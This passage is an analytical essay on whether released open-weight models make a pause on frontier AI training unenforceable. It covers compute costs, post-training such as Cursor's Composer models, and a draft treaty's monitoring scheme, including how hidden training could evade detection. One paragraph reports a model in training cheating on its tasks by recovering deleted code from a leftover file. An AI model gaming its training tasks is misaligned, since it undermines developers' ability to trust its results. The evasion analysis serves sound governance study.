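Someone who ran LLaMA from a torrent in March 2023 had a working model but no licence to use it. Most people have a licence to use Kimi K3.1 Pro but don't have a working model.

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit into fast memory. People often shrink a model by rounding each weight to 4 bits, or half a byte, usually at some cost in quality. Counting the weights only, the largest Llama 2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro then need:

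- 70 billion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 35 gigabytes
- 2.8 trillion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

Llama 2 fits on a single data-centre accelerator chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs 17.5 of them, so eighteen in practice. Maiwald and colleagues assume that an H100, a common chip with this much memory, rents for $4 an hour. At that rate, eighteen would cost $72 an hour, or about $630,000 for a year of continuous use. A small company or a determined individual with savings could rent them for some hours, but hardly anyone could run the model at home.

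A model needs memory for the text it is working on as well as for its weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calculated the largest model that would fit on the RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory that cost under $2,500 in 2025. With some memory set aside for the software and for a text of about 8,000 tokens, the card can hold a model of around 40 billion parameters at 4 bits. Models that reason at length before they answer may write 20,000 tokens, which by the same arithmetic would lower the limit to about 25 billion parameters. People can run bigger models by moving part of the weights into ordinary memory, but this makes them much slower.

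The largest open-weight models are available to far fewer people than the word "open" suggests. Someone who has to rent eighteen accelerators needs a company willing to provide them, which gives governments some influence over who runs a model even when they can't control the files. Keeping a copy is much easier than running it. The 1.4 terabytes of weights fit on one ordinary hard drive and take about 31 hours to download at 100 megabits per second, so a person who can't run the model now can store it until the hardware gets cheaper.

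Developers keep publishing smaller models that do as well as older large ones, and people can run some of these at home. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming card are 6 to 12 months behind the best models in the world. It drew a trend line through each group's scores and averaged the distance between the lines. The open-weight models were 6.3 months behind on a combined index of several tests, a little over 7 months behind on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months behind in a ranking based on users' votes. Epoch AI warns that the real gap may be somewhat longer, since developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

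The estimate dates from August 2025, which is old for this field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed nothing newer on consumer hardware in late November 2026, so it is unclear whether the gap has grown or shrunk since.

Epoch AI's figures also include GPT-4, which the 2023 letter took as its limit. The June 2023 version scored 31 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. In April 2024 Microsoft published Phi-3 Medium, which has 14 billion parameters and scored 33 per cent. Two months later Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, passed the same version of GPT-4 in the users' ranking. By these two measures, one person with a gaming card could run a model at the letter's limit within about a year.

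### What permanence means for a pause

The argument is right that governments and companies cannot count on removing a released model from circulation, though they can make it harder to get and, if it is very large, harder to run. The weights already published therefore set a minimum level of available capability that no pause can lower.

The permanence of released weights does not raise that minimum, however, because the files don't improve on their own. The level available at home rose between 2023 and 2025 because developers trained and published new small models. Some of that could continue under a pause if the small models stayed below the compute threshold, depending on what the rule allows and what people go on to build.

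A pause on new training was never meant to reduce the capabilities that released models already provide. If governments had stopped frontier training on 1 December 2026, people could still have done everything with Kimi K3.1 Pro that they could do the day before.

Because released weights can't be taken back, every strong open-weight release before a pause permanently raises the level of capability from which the pause would start. This gives a government that expects to want a pause at some point a reason to begin sooner, or to care more about what developers publish in the meantime, rather than a reason to give up on pausing.

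However, the minimum can rise even if the weights never change, because what a model can do depends partly on its computing time for each answer and on its tools, such as web search and programs that let it work through a task in many steps. Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that cheaper chips would make existing models more capable. Casper and colleagues use the term "capability overhang" for abilities that a model could show after simple modifications but does not show in the developer's tests, and say researchers understand these poorly for open-weight models. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. The model was already public by then, so withdrawing it would not have removed the existing copies.

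The "minimum" is therefore neither fixed nor fully known. A model that seemed safe enough to publish may seem less safe two years later, and a pause on training would not stop people from writing better tools for it. But they would write those tools without a pause too, so this is a reason for caution about releases more than an argument against pausing. A pause might even slow that work a little, since developers increasingly use the newest models to write software. It would also give defenders time to study the existing models while no stronger ones were being added, and to prepare for what those models can do, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA more strictly, as Petropoulos and colleagues recommend.

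Better tools can make a released model more capable without changing its weights. Anyone who has downloaded the model can also train it further, which could raise the minimum capability that remains available by much more.

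## What can be built from downloaded weights

The building premise is that anyone with the weights can continue AI development. That could mean running the model, adding tools around it, post-training it, using it to train another model, or pretraining a stronger successor. The weights are most of what a person needs for some of these and almost no help for others.

### What the work takes besides the weights

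Running a model takes chips with enough memory. The chips needed for the most capable version of Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, would cost several million dollars, according to Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026). The later K3.1 Pro is the same size.

Adding tools takes programmers and more computing time per answer, because a model that works through a task in fifty steps writes far more text than one that replies at once. The surrounding software can also greatly affect how well a model performs. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, tested Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of real software repairs. The model scored 65.1 per cent with Cursor's software, whereas Moonshot had reported 73.0 per cent for the same weights with its own software. Other test settings may explain part of that difference.

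Post-training needs examples for the model to imitate, or tasks with a way to grade its attempts, and people who know how to use them. It also needs much more memory than running the model. For each weight, the usual training algorithm stores a proposed correction and two running averages of past corrections, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter. The largest Llama 2 would therefore need 1.12 terabytes, or fourteen data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. The low-rank method that Luke Sernau praised in his Google memo avoids most of this extra memory.

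Distillation requires a second model, usually a smaller one, whose starting weights can also be downloaded for free. The holder pays to run the first model and post-train the second.

Pretraining a successor takes trillions of tokens of text, thousands of chips for weeks or months, and engineers who can keep the chips running. A larger model normally starts from random numbers, so the old weights aren't reused. The old model can still help by writing or sorting training text and assisting the programmers.

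### Counting the computation

Developers estimate the computation in a training run with a simple rule. For each token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens, the total is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

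For the largest Llama 2, this gives 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

The GPU hours that Touvron and colleagues reported are consistent with the rule's estimate. Meta used 1,720,320 hours of Nvidia A100 time, or about 6.2 billion seconds, which implies that each chip did about 136 trillion useful operations per second. That is about 43 per cent of the A100's advertised peak of 312 trillion for this kind of arithmetic, a normal rate for a large training run.

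Epoch AI has estimated how much computation was used to train two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Neither developer has published a figure, so both estimates could be fairly inaccurate.

| Work | FLOP | Compared with pretraining Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B writes a billion tokens | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 1/6,000 |
| Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on a billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 1/2,000 |
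| Pretraining Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Training GPT-4 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | about 24 times |
| Training Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | about 600 times |

Fine-tuning on a billion tokens, a large amount for that purpose, would have taken about 860 chip-hours on Meta's hardware. At $4 per chip-hour, the rent that Maiwald and colleagues assumed for a faster chip, this would cost about $3,400. At the same rate, pretraining Llama 2 70B would cost $6.9 million, a run the size of GPT-4's about $160 million, and one the size of Grok 4's about $4 billion. Newer chips do more work per hour, so the actual costs would be lower, but the ratios between them would stay the same.

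The download saved its users the 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP that Meta had used to train the model. That is nearly all the compute needed to adapt the model, but only about 4 per cent of what it would take to train a new GPT-4 and less than 0.2 per cent for a new Grok 4, even if all of Meta's computation could count towards the new model. A release is therefore most useful to people whose projects are modest compared with the model they downloaded.

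There is also no sharp line between training a model further and pretraining it. Touvron and colleagues found that Llama 2 was still improving when they stopped at 2 trillion tokens, so someone who downloaded it could in principle have continued the training. But each extra trillion tokens would have required half as much computation as the original run, and matching GPT-4's computation would have taken about 46 trillion.

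The amount of computation used to build a model is only a rough guide to its capability, because better methods get more out of each operation, but it does indicate who can afford to build it.

### How far further training has carried released models

Meta provided an early example in August 2023, when it published Code Llama, a family of programming models made by training Llama 2 on 500 billion more tokens, mostly code. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 13-billion-parameter version rose from 20.1 to 36.0 per cent on the programming test HumanEval, and the 34-billion version from 22.6 to 48.8. A 70-billion version followed in January 2024. Trained on a trillion tokens of code, it scored 53.0, up from about 30 before the extra training, compared with 67.0 for GPT-4. These gains were large, but they required between a quarter and a half as much training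 again, and the models improved mainly at programming.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it built by using reinforcement learning to make its own open-weight model V3 reason at length before answering. During this training, the first version of R1 improved from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. DeepSeek later reported that training R1 took about 147,000 GPU hours, roughly 5 per cent of the 2.8 million it had used for V3.

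DeepSeek then distilled R1 into six smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family, using about 800,000 examples, most written by R1. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 72.6 per cent on AIME. The same Qwen model scored only 47.0 when trained with reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples. A developer with a small model therefore does better to train it on a strong reasoning model's examples than to repeat the reinforcement learning that produced the strong model. But none of the six models matched R1, which scored 79.8. The DeepSeek researchers thought that surpassing the best existing models might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

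Cursor's Composer line is probably the furthest that anyone is known to have taken somebody else's weights. Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Users worked this out, and Moonshot then confirmed it in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that described Cursor's access to the model as part of an authorised commercial partnership. A Cursor co-founder called the omission "a miss", according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).

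The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor built its model from Kimi K2.5, which it chose after comparing several base models. The company continued pretraining Kimi on a large body of text, mostly code, then briefly fine-tuned it on coding tasks before starting reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model made several attempts at a programming task inside a copy of Cursor's product, the system graded them, and the training algorithm adjusted the weights to favour what had worked best. In a trial on a smaller Qwen model, the researchers had found that more training on code beforehand led to better results after the same round of reinforcement learning.

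| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

These are Cursor's own measurements, apart from the Claude score on Terminal-Bench, which comes from a public leaderboard. Composer 2 gained most on CursorBench, a private set of tasks from the work of Cursor's engineers. One would expect it to do best there, because Cursor trained the model on similar work with the same software. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain is 8.6 points using Cursor's measurement of the base model, but only 0.7 using Moonshot's. Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, gives firmer evidence of a gain, because Composer 2 scored about 11 points above even Moonshot's figure for Kimi K2.5.

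Cursor's results suggest that someone who downloads a model can use reinforcement learning to add abilities the original lacked, though this is one company's result in one field. Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning adds any ability. They think it mostly teaches a model to produce, more reliably, solutions that it could already find by luck. If so, training should improve the average attempt at a task but leave the best of several attempts about the same. Cursor found that both improved.

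Composer 2.5 followed in May, built from the same Kimi K2.5 weights. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. In one kind of task, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model being trained has to rebuild it and pass the program's original tests. No human expert has to write or grade such tasks, but the model learned to cheat. In one case it found a leftover file and used it to reconstruct a deleted piece of code. Cursor's staff caught this with the help of other AI agents.

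Composer 2.5, which was built on downloaded weights, scored about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on coding benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reported that the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third on its index of coding agents and first on a narrow but difficult set of software tasks.

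### What Composer cost

Cursor has not published the total computation used in its training, but it has given proportions. The Indian Express reported that, according to Cursor executive Lee Robinson, only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from the base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much computation as Moonshot's. For Composer 2.5, Cursor put its own share at 85 per cent, nearly six times the base model's.

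These proportions allow a rough estimate of total training compute. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, and the formula uses the smaller number. Moonshot has reported about 15.5 trillion training tokens for Kimi K2 and about 15 trillion more for K2.5. The base model's training compute was therefore 6 × 32 billion × 30.5 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Robinson is right that this was a quarter of the total, Composer 2 took about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the estimate for GPT-4. The equivalent figure for Composer 2.5 is 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

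The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because Cursor hasn't explained how it counts computation. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts rather than adjusting weights, and the company may or may not include that. Still, Cursor clearly spent far more than the $100 that fine-tuning jobs cost in 2023. It used graphics chips in three regions, and a partner company, Fireworks AI, ran the model that produced the attempts. Each attempt needed its own simulated computer, and Cursor's system could start more than 500 of these per second in each cluster.

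Cursor no longer starts from downloaded weights. In May it announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computation. By the estimate above, that would be about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the amount used for Grok 4. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported in June that the company expected the model to be useful beyond coding. In July, Constantin (2026), in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*, described it as intended to compete with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

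The change of plan suggests that Cursor saw a limit to what it could get from Kimi K2.5. But the company had other reasons to switch. It had been criticised for relying on a Chinese model, and it had less need of anyone else's weights because SpaceX, which was buying it, owned a data centre with the equivalent of a million H100 chips.

### Whether holders can do what a frontier laboratory does

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about AI risk, explains why he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open. In 2016 they expected AI to consist of clever algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone with a copy to be a frontier laboratory. He thinks the world has turned out less frightening because people with an open-weight model "can use it but not improve upon it".

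Composer shows that this is false if taken literally. Alexander probably meant something narrower, because in the same essay he warns that anyone can retrain a released model to hack. A more plausible version of his claim is that people can change a released model in many ways but can't turn it into the best model in the world without a great deal of computing power.

*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), a LessWrong post of 24 November, makes the same point about recursive self-improvement. Its author thinks that today's open-weight models are not intelligent enough for this and can't work for long enough without help. Even with better models, smaller laboratories would lack the computing power for the necessary research and training. The author works for a company that serves open-weight models, and so has an interest in keeping them unrestricted. But the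 post supports a halt to frontier development and argues that governments could impose one without banning open weights, which contradicts the argument that released weights make a pause impossible.

One reply is that post-training now accounts for more of a model's usefulness, and anyone with the weights can do it. DeepSeek's R1 is strong evidence for this. A modest amount of extra training turned V3, an ordinary model, into R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time. Because V3's weights were public, another company could have done this first.

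But post-training has also become much more expensive. R1's took about 5 per cent as much computing time as its base model, while fourteen months later Cursor was using three times as much as its base model had taken. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a $10 billion industry that hires experts to design simulated work for models to practise on, and frontier laboratories buy these simulations by the thousand. Distillation is cheaper, and Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* estimates that it can multiply a small company's effective computing power severalfold, but it works only while there is a stronger model to copy. The more progress depends on post-training, the more a holder of weights can do in theory, but post-training at the highest level has so far also become more expensive.

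The other reply is that a group with few engineers could use an open-weight model as a research assistant to write its training code, design experiments and look for faults. CursorBench gives some idea of how realistic this is, since its tasks come from the daily work of people at an AI company. One task is to find out why a program that scores a model's attempts keeps reporting failures that did not happen. Composer 2 completed about 61 per cent of the tasks, close to the best closed models of the time.

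The frontier laboratories are still ahead because they have the chips to run experiments and train on the results. Programming help does not explain their lead if a model built on free weights is nearly as good at programming as the closed ones. Even instant and perfect programming would only double the speed of a research project that spends half its time waiting for training runs.

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from Anthropic, a laboratory with abundant resources. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the change to Anthropic's own use of AI. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports two objections, that Anthropic had removed a good deal of data from the public report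 and that its spending on computing power had been growing even faster than its models' abilities. If the critics are right, the finding is another sign that computation matters most. Even if METR is right, Anthropic achieved the doubling with its best internal models and a huge supply of chips, so someone with a downloaded model should expect a smaller speedup.

AI self-improvement would not necessarily run away once it had started. Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI's effect on its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he admits that forecasters have often underestimated AI. Lambert also expects no sudden takeoff in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He thinks AI is making research much easier, but that only two or three laboratories have both the best models and the resources to build the next ones.

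People who worry about open models point to the number of users. Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, counts wide use in the models' favour. He writes in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that Hugging Face hosts two million open models and that 79 per cent of developers build with them. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay of February 2026, says it is hard to believe that nothing important will come from millions of developers building on open models. But most of that activity is use or light adaptation, and a million small fine-tuning jobs don't add up to a frontier training run unless somebody finds a way to combine them.

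The essay quotes a reply from Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. He expects open models to matter little because closed models will be so much stronger by the time a small laboratory catches up. His argument assumes that the leading developers keep building stronger models, which they would not do in a pause, so it gives supporters of a pause no reason to worry less about open models.

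### How much of the premise survives

The claim that anyone can build on downloaded weights is accurate for running small models, writing tools and fine-tuning. A person with a few thousand dollars can noticeably change a model the size of Llama 2, in helpful or harmful ways.

Only a rich company could do work like Cursor's. Cursor had raised $2.3 billion in a single round the year before and had annual revenue of around $2 billion. Perhaps dozens of firms could do the same, with more each year as chips improve. Starting from Moonshot's weights, they can reach the frontier in one field without pretraining a model themselves. That is a much stronger result than the tinkering that impressed Sernau in 2023.

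There is no public example of anyone using somebody else's weights to build a model that is better overall than the best existing one. Doing so would take most of what a frontier laboratory needs, and the download would save only a small part of the cost. The premise therefore fails for such models, at least for now. A cheap new post-training method, like R1's in January 2025, could change this, because everyone with a strong model could apply it immediately.

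A pause would therefore have to cover post-training. If its rules counted only pretraining, a company could legally download the strongest open-weight model on the day the pause began and use several times that model's original computation to improve it. Counting the base model's computation and post-training together would close most of that loophole. Composer 2.5's total would still be less than a tenth of Grok 4's, so a limit set near the frontier would allow such projects, and one low enough to stop them would apply to many more companies.

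## Whether scattered development can be monitored

A limit on a model's total training works only if somebody can measure that training. According to the monitoring premise, nobody can, because people everywhere have the weights and could be training them. That is true of small fine-tuning jobs, which a pause wouldn't forbid. But the premise supports the argument against a pause only if it is also true of the much larger training runs that a pause would forbid.

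People have been drafting international limits of this kind since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a text for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a far more detailed design. MIRI is a non-profit that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until they can do so safely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. They want a halt that could last for decades, so their limits are much stricter than the limit in the 2023 letter. They accept that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

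### How inspectors would check a limit

Monitoring would start at the chip factories, because there are few of them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the fast memory these chips need, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, which complicates monitoring. Inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to the data centre where its owner installs it.

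Governments would also have to find the chips that companies already own. The draft gives them 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chip that Scher and colleagues use as their unit, and to bring it into a declared site. They could use sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity consumption and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers. Countries would update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Companies would still own their chips, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely.

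Anyone planning a training run above a set size would report it in advance, with the code, the training data and the expected amount of computation. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only methods from an approved list and could ask for copies of the model during training.

To check that owners use their chips as declared, inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun declared jobs to see whether the results match. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one, so inspectors could install slow cables at sites that are only supposed to run models. Chips might one day report on their own use, but Scher and colleagues think developing versions secure enough to rely on would take two to five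 years.

A government that suspected an undeclared site could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. This looks like one of the weaker parts of the draft, because the United States and China must both agree to an inspection, so either could block an inspection of itself. Each would still have its satellites and spies, and could learn something from the other's refusal.

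Most of this has precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 surveillance cameras. Scher and colleagues say such precedents show that a scheme is feasible, but not that it would work. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the treaty that the agency helps to enforce.

### What the draft would permit

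The draft agreement bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires a report and approval for any run above 10²² FLOP. For models that already exist when the agreement starts, it bans any post-training above 10²³ FLOP.

That last limit is there largely because of open weights. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of those models' weights would already be public. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using the public models, but think governments can stop people from making large changes to them. So they fully accept the premise that released weights can't be recalled, and still believe that a halt is technically possible.

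Here is how some of the work described earlier would fare, assuming that the original models were older than the agreement.

| Training | FLOP | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on a billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | Free |
| Turning Llama 2 13B into Code Llama | 3.9 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| Turning Llama 2 70B into Code Llama | 4.2 × 10²³ | Banned |
| Pretraining Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
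| Cursor's own share of Composer 2 | about 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Banned |
| Training GPT-4 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | Banned |

Llama 2 falls just under the main limit, so Meta could have trained it under this agreement, with American and Chinese officials monitoring the work. But a project like Cursor's would exceed the post-training limit by a factor of more than 170. DeepSeek's R1 would have exceeded it by much less. Scher and colleagues estimate that training its base model, V3, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the post-training took about 5 per cent as much, as the reported chip hours suggest, it used roughly 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about 50 per cent over the limit. Since R1 was such a large improvement on V3, a limit at this level still leaves room to make released models noticeably better.

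Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do than how much computation goes into them. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit computation instead and set the limit low. The draft would allow exceptions for applications such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

### How big a hidden project could be

Scher and colleagues give rough guesses of how hard it would be to find a data centre of a given size. They also assume that an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a figure they call realistic but optimistic. Together, these give a rough idea of how much computation a project could do before anyone found it.

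| H100s | How easy to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Very hard | 2 years | 20 years | 1,000 years |
| 100 | Hard | 4 months | 3 years | 160 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 4 months | 16 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 12 days | 19 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 28 hours | 2 months |

Secretly training a model at the scale of the leading ones looks very difficult. A group with 1,000 chips would need 16 years to match the computation used to train Grok 4. A group with 10,000 would need to stay hidden for more than a year and a half, in a building that intelligence agencies can probably locate. Matching the leading models released since Grok 4 would take even more computation.

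It is unclear whether anyone would notice a training run between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, which a thousand chips could finish in two weeks to four months. Inspectors could with some confidence enforce a pause that applied only near the frontier, but the MIRI limit would require them to find projects at least a hundred times smaller. A lower limit gives a bigger safety margin if some cheating goes undetected, but it also makes undetected cheating more likely.

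These are guesses about present conditions. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that large secret government facilities probably didn't exist, but warned that governments might build some once they saw how much AI mattered. A secret data centre run by a state is much harder to detect than one that a company hides from the state.

### Where open weights make the work harder

Publishing a model doesn't create any chips, so Meta's release of Llama 2 didn't change how inspectors could watch chip factories, count chips and register clusters.

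The size of the largest open-weight models would make inspection a little easier. An unregistered cluster under the draft can have at most 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount on 16 H100s. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs 1,400 gigabytes for its weights alone, even after heavy rounding, so anyone who wanted to run it at a useful speed would need a registered cluster. Training it in full takes about 16 bytes per parameter, which adds up to 35 times the memory limit. The largest model that someone could fully train on an unregistered cluster has about 80 billion parameters, a little more than the biggest Llama 2.

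Scher and colleagues defend the 16-chip floor partly because a cluster that size would take two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. But someone who starts from downloaded weights faces the lower post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP, which 16 H100s would reach in about 73 days. They would be breaking the rules from the second week, when they passed the reporting threshold without reporting the run, but nobody would be inspecting them. With about $500,000 of chips at 2025 prices, a small group could post-train a medium-sized model past the legal limit within a few months. The result would be nowhere near the frontier, but it is still a gap in the draft, and it exists only because of open weights. The draft lets the agreement's technical body lower the floor, perhaps to eight chips, although clusters that small would be even harder to find.

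Open weights also give inspectors more places to watch. Any data centre that runs an open-weight model for customers has both the weights and the chips, and its owner could switch from running the model to training it. Reinforcement learning makes that switch harder to detect, because the model spends much of its training generating attempts, which is the same work it does when answering customers. The attempts can also be generated at different sites, as Cursor's training showed, so slow connections between sites would hinder reinforcement learning less than pretraining.

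A more serious problem would arise if a model were dangerous just to run. Scher and colleagues designed the agreement to control training, but they say governments would also have to control the use of a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. That would take much more invasive measures. If such a model's weights were public, governments could still police the big data centres that ran it, but they would have to monitor everything people did there, not just training.

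In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models weren't obviously good enough at AI research for this to matter much. That judgement looks weaker after METR found that Anthropic had doubled its pace, mostly by using its own AI. Anthropic's models were closed, and danielms argued in November that open-weight ones still weren't good enough. But a government that wants to rely on controlling training has a reason to act before anyone can download a model that can do AI research.

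### Why a fixed limit loses its force

The strongest technical objection to compute limits is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. A capability that now takes more computation than the limit allows will eventually be achievable within it.

Suppose a capability now takes *C* FLOP to produce, the limit is *L*, and the computation needed falls by a factor of *g* each year. The capability fits under the limit after

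*t* = log(*C* / *L*) / log(*g*) years.

If training the model takes 10²⁵ FLOP today and the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, then *C* / *L* is 10. The last column below gives the same calculation for a model that took as much computation as Grok 4, for which the ratio is 500.

| Yearly efficiency gain | From 10²⁵ FLOP to 10²⁴ | From 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 3.5 years |
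| 16 times | 10 months | 2.2 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.5 years |

Scher and colleagues use the slowest rate, which comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), a study of models published between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. That range means a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times, so a tenfold reduction could take between 1.4 and 3.9 years. A later analysis by Epoch AI researchers, which used scores on many benchmarks, estimated a yearly gain of around six times.

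The two highest rates come from a blog post Aaron Scher published a month after the draft. He compared how much computation later models needed to match the scores of earlier ones, and estimated that the amount fell by a factor of between 16 and 60 a year. He described this as a quick analysis that could contain serious mistakes. The estimates also reflect more than better algorithms, because later developers have better training data, some of it written by stronger models, and may tune their models for the tests.

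If the true rate is near 60, the limit in the draft would only briefly keep developers from reproducing capabilities that already exist. If it is near 3, a government would have a few years to notice the trend and lower the limit, which the draft allows. Inspectors would also see some of the progress in the medium-sized runs they approve. But progress can come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, reduced the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

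Lowering the limit also makes monitoring harder, because inspectors have to find smaller clusters. With a threefold gain each year, the 16-chip floor would have to drop to about five chips after one year, two after two years and 0.6 after three. After four years it would be 0.2 of an H100, or roughly one good gaming card. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether governments could monitor people's home computers at all, and that governments shouldn't want to.

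One reply is that these gains would slow during a pause because researchers could no longer run large experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) provides some evidence for this. It tested many of the improvements behind the historical trend on small models and could account for only a tiny part of the total gain. Most of the rest seemed to come from changes that help more as the amount of computation grows, especially the switch to the transformer. The paper concluded that small models had gained efficiency far more slowly than people had assumed. If so, a group confined to small runs would benefit less from new ideas than the headline rates suggest, and would find it harder to tell which ideas were worth scaling up.

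I think this reply works better for new capabilities than for old ones. A small developer who wants to match an existing model can distil it, and if that model has open weights, it would remain available during a pause. The high catch-up rates might therefore continue for a while, until the small models had learned what they could from the released ones. Nobody can distil a model that doesn't exist yet, so going beyond the best existing model within the limit would depend on finding better methods, which is slower and less certain.

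Scher and colleagues don't want to rely on a slowdown, so they would also restrict research. Their draft bans research on methods that sharply reduce the computation needed to train general-purpose AI, and it forbids people to teach, fund or publish such research. The ban could well cover a new technique as useful as low-rank adaptation. Research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal.

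Scher and colleagues think this is enforceable because few people can do the work. They count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, of whom perhaps only a few hundred are critical. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and encourage whistleblowers, with asylum for those who need it. This would probably stop most research at large companies, since a business has little use for a prohibited method that it can't publish, sell or get past an inspector. But they acknowledge that a few people working on a different approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find. For that sort of work, the premise that development can't be monitored seems to be right.

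### Training over the internet

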